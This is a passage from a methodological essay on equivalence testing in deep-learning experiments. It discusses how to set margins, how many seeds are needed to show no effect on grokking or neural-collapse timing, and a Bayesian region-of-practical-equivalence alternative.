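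The result is more informative when compared with a specific theory, such as that the norm shrinks by a constant percentage per epoch and collapse happens when it reaches 1.1. The time to collapse would then be proportional to ln(starting norm / 1.1). Networks that start at 4.9 instead of 16.2 should collapse about 39 epochs sooner, but they collapsed 30 epochs later on average, and the interval just excludes the prediction. That exclusion is fragile with three seeds, but it is stronger evidence than the p-value because it rules out an effect of a stated size.

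The intervention was also temporary. Training pulled the norm back before the collapse, so the experiment tested only a changed starting point. Truong and colleagues liken this null result to their own experiment with the weight norm, where rescaling the norm once had little effect but holding it had a large one. This comparison does not establish that holding the feature norm would change the timing of neural collapse. Testing that would require clamping the feature norm throughout the second phase.

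### Choosing the margin

Knopov and Shvai recommend setting the margin at the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. In Knopov's study, one method was more complicated to implement, and a gain of less than 0.01 would not have justified the extra work. That is a reasonable basis for a margin, but Knopov chose the margin during the analysis and should have fixed it before the experiment.

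In their pretraining study, Liu and colleagues compared differences in loss with the variation between seeds and with the difference of about 0.01 that optimizer research conventionally treats as meaningful. In their main comparisons, the gaps between runs with matched effective learning rates were too small to count by either standard.

The convention is a better standard than seed variation for judging a claim about causes. Seed variation measures how much runs differ from one another, which matters to someone who will train a single model. An intervention can shift the average by less than this variation and still have a real effect, which enough runs will reveal.

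A margin tied to the noise also makes careless experiments look conclusive. If δ = ks for some constant k, the formula becomes

n = 17.1 / k²

and the noise cancels out. With a margin of one standard deviation, about 18 runs per arm are always enough, however erratic the runs are. Doubling the noise simply doubles the effect that counts as nothing. In the entropy study, ordinary runs had a standard deviation of roughly 4,000 steps, so a delay of 28% would pass as no delay. Setting the margin as a fixed value of Cohen's d has the same flaw. So does choosing the smallest difference that the available runs could detect, which Lakens allows as a fallback when there is no better basis.

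For a theory, the margin should be the smallest effect that would count against it. Grokking times call for a ratio, such as a slowdown of 25%, with δ = ln 1.25 on the logarithmic scale. The five identically configured runs in the entropy study have a standard deviation of about 0.40 in the logarithm of grokking time. With that much noise, the formula gives these numbers of seeds:

| Largest slowdown that counts as none | Seeds per arm, unpaired |
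|---|---|
| 10% | 309 |
| 25% | 57 |
| 50% | 18 |
| 100% | 6 |

These figures are rough because most of the variance comes from a single slow run. In the clamp experiments the spread was closer to 0.1, so a margin of 25% would need only about five seeds. To show that a quantity has no effect, it therefore helps to look first for a setting with consistent grokking times.

The entropy study would need such a test to support its claim that entropy, not the norm, is the proximate driver. Grokking under mixing took longer when the norm was matched, but the 90% interval for the difference is roughly −2,100 to 8,600 steps. The norm's contribution could therefore be zero or larger than the 5,060-step delay that the study attributes to mixing.

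The right margin also depends on how precise the claim is. Truong and colleagues treat the exponents of their delay law at four moduli as one shared value, partly because the confidence intervals overlap, but overlap does not show that the exponents are equal. The largest and smallest exponents imply that a 15% higher norm slows grokking 3.3-fold at modulus 41 and 2.9-fold at modulus 71. That difference is negligible for a claim that the slowdown is about threefold, but it could matter a good deal for a theory that predicts the same exponent at every modulus, especially since the exponent falls steadily from the smallest modulus to the largest.

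### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis uses the same margin but gives a more direct result, the probability that the true difference lies between −δ and δ given the data. The researcher starts with a prior distribution for the difference, updates it with the results, and adds up the probability inside that range. In 2017, Benavoli and colleagues proposed this approach for comparing classifiers, under the name "region of practical equivalence".

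With a flat prior, the probability of equivalence is approximately one minus the sum of the two one-sided p-values. It is about 0.96 for the comparison of optimizers and about 0.53 for Knopov's two runs per method. The second figure is easier to interpret than a failed test because it means the methods are about as likely to be equivalent as not, but with so few runs, a different prior could change it considerably. The Bayesian approach still requires a margin. Knopov and Shvai note that it does not limit the rate of false claims as their test does, and that it has no formula for the number of runs.
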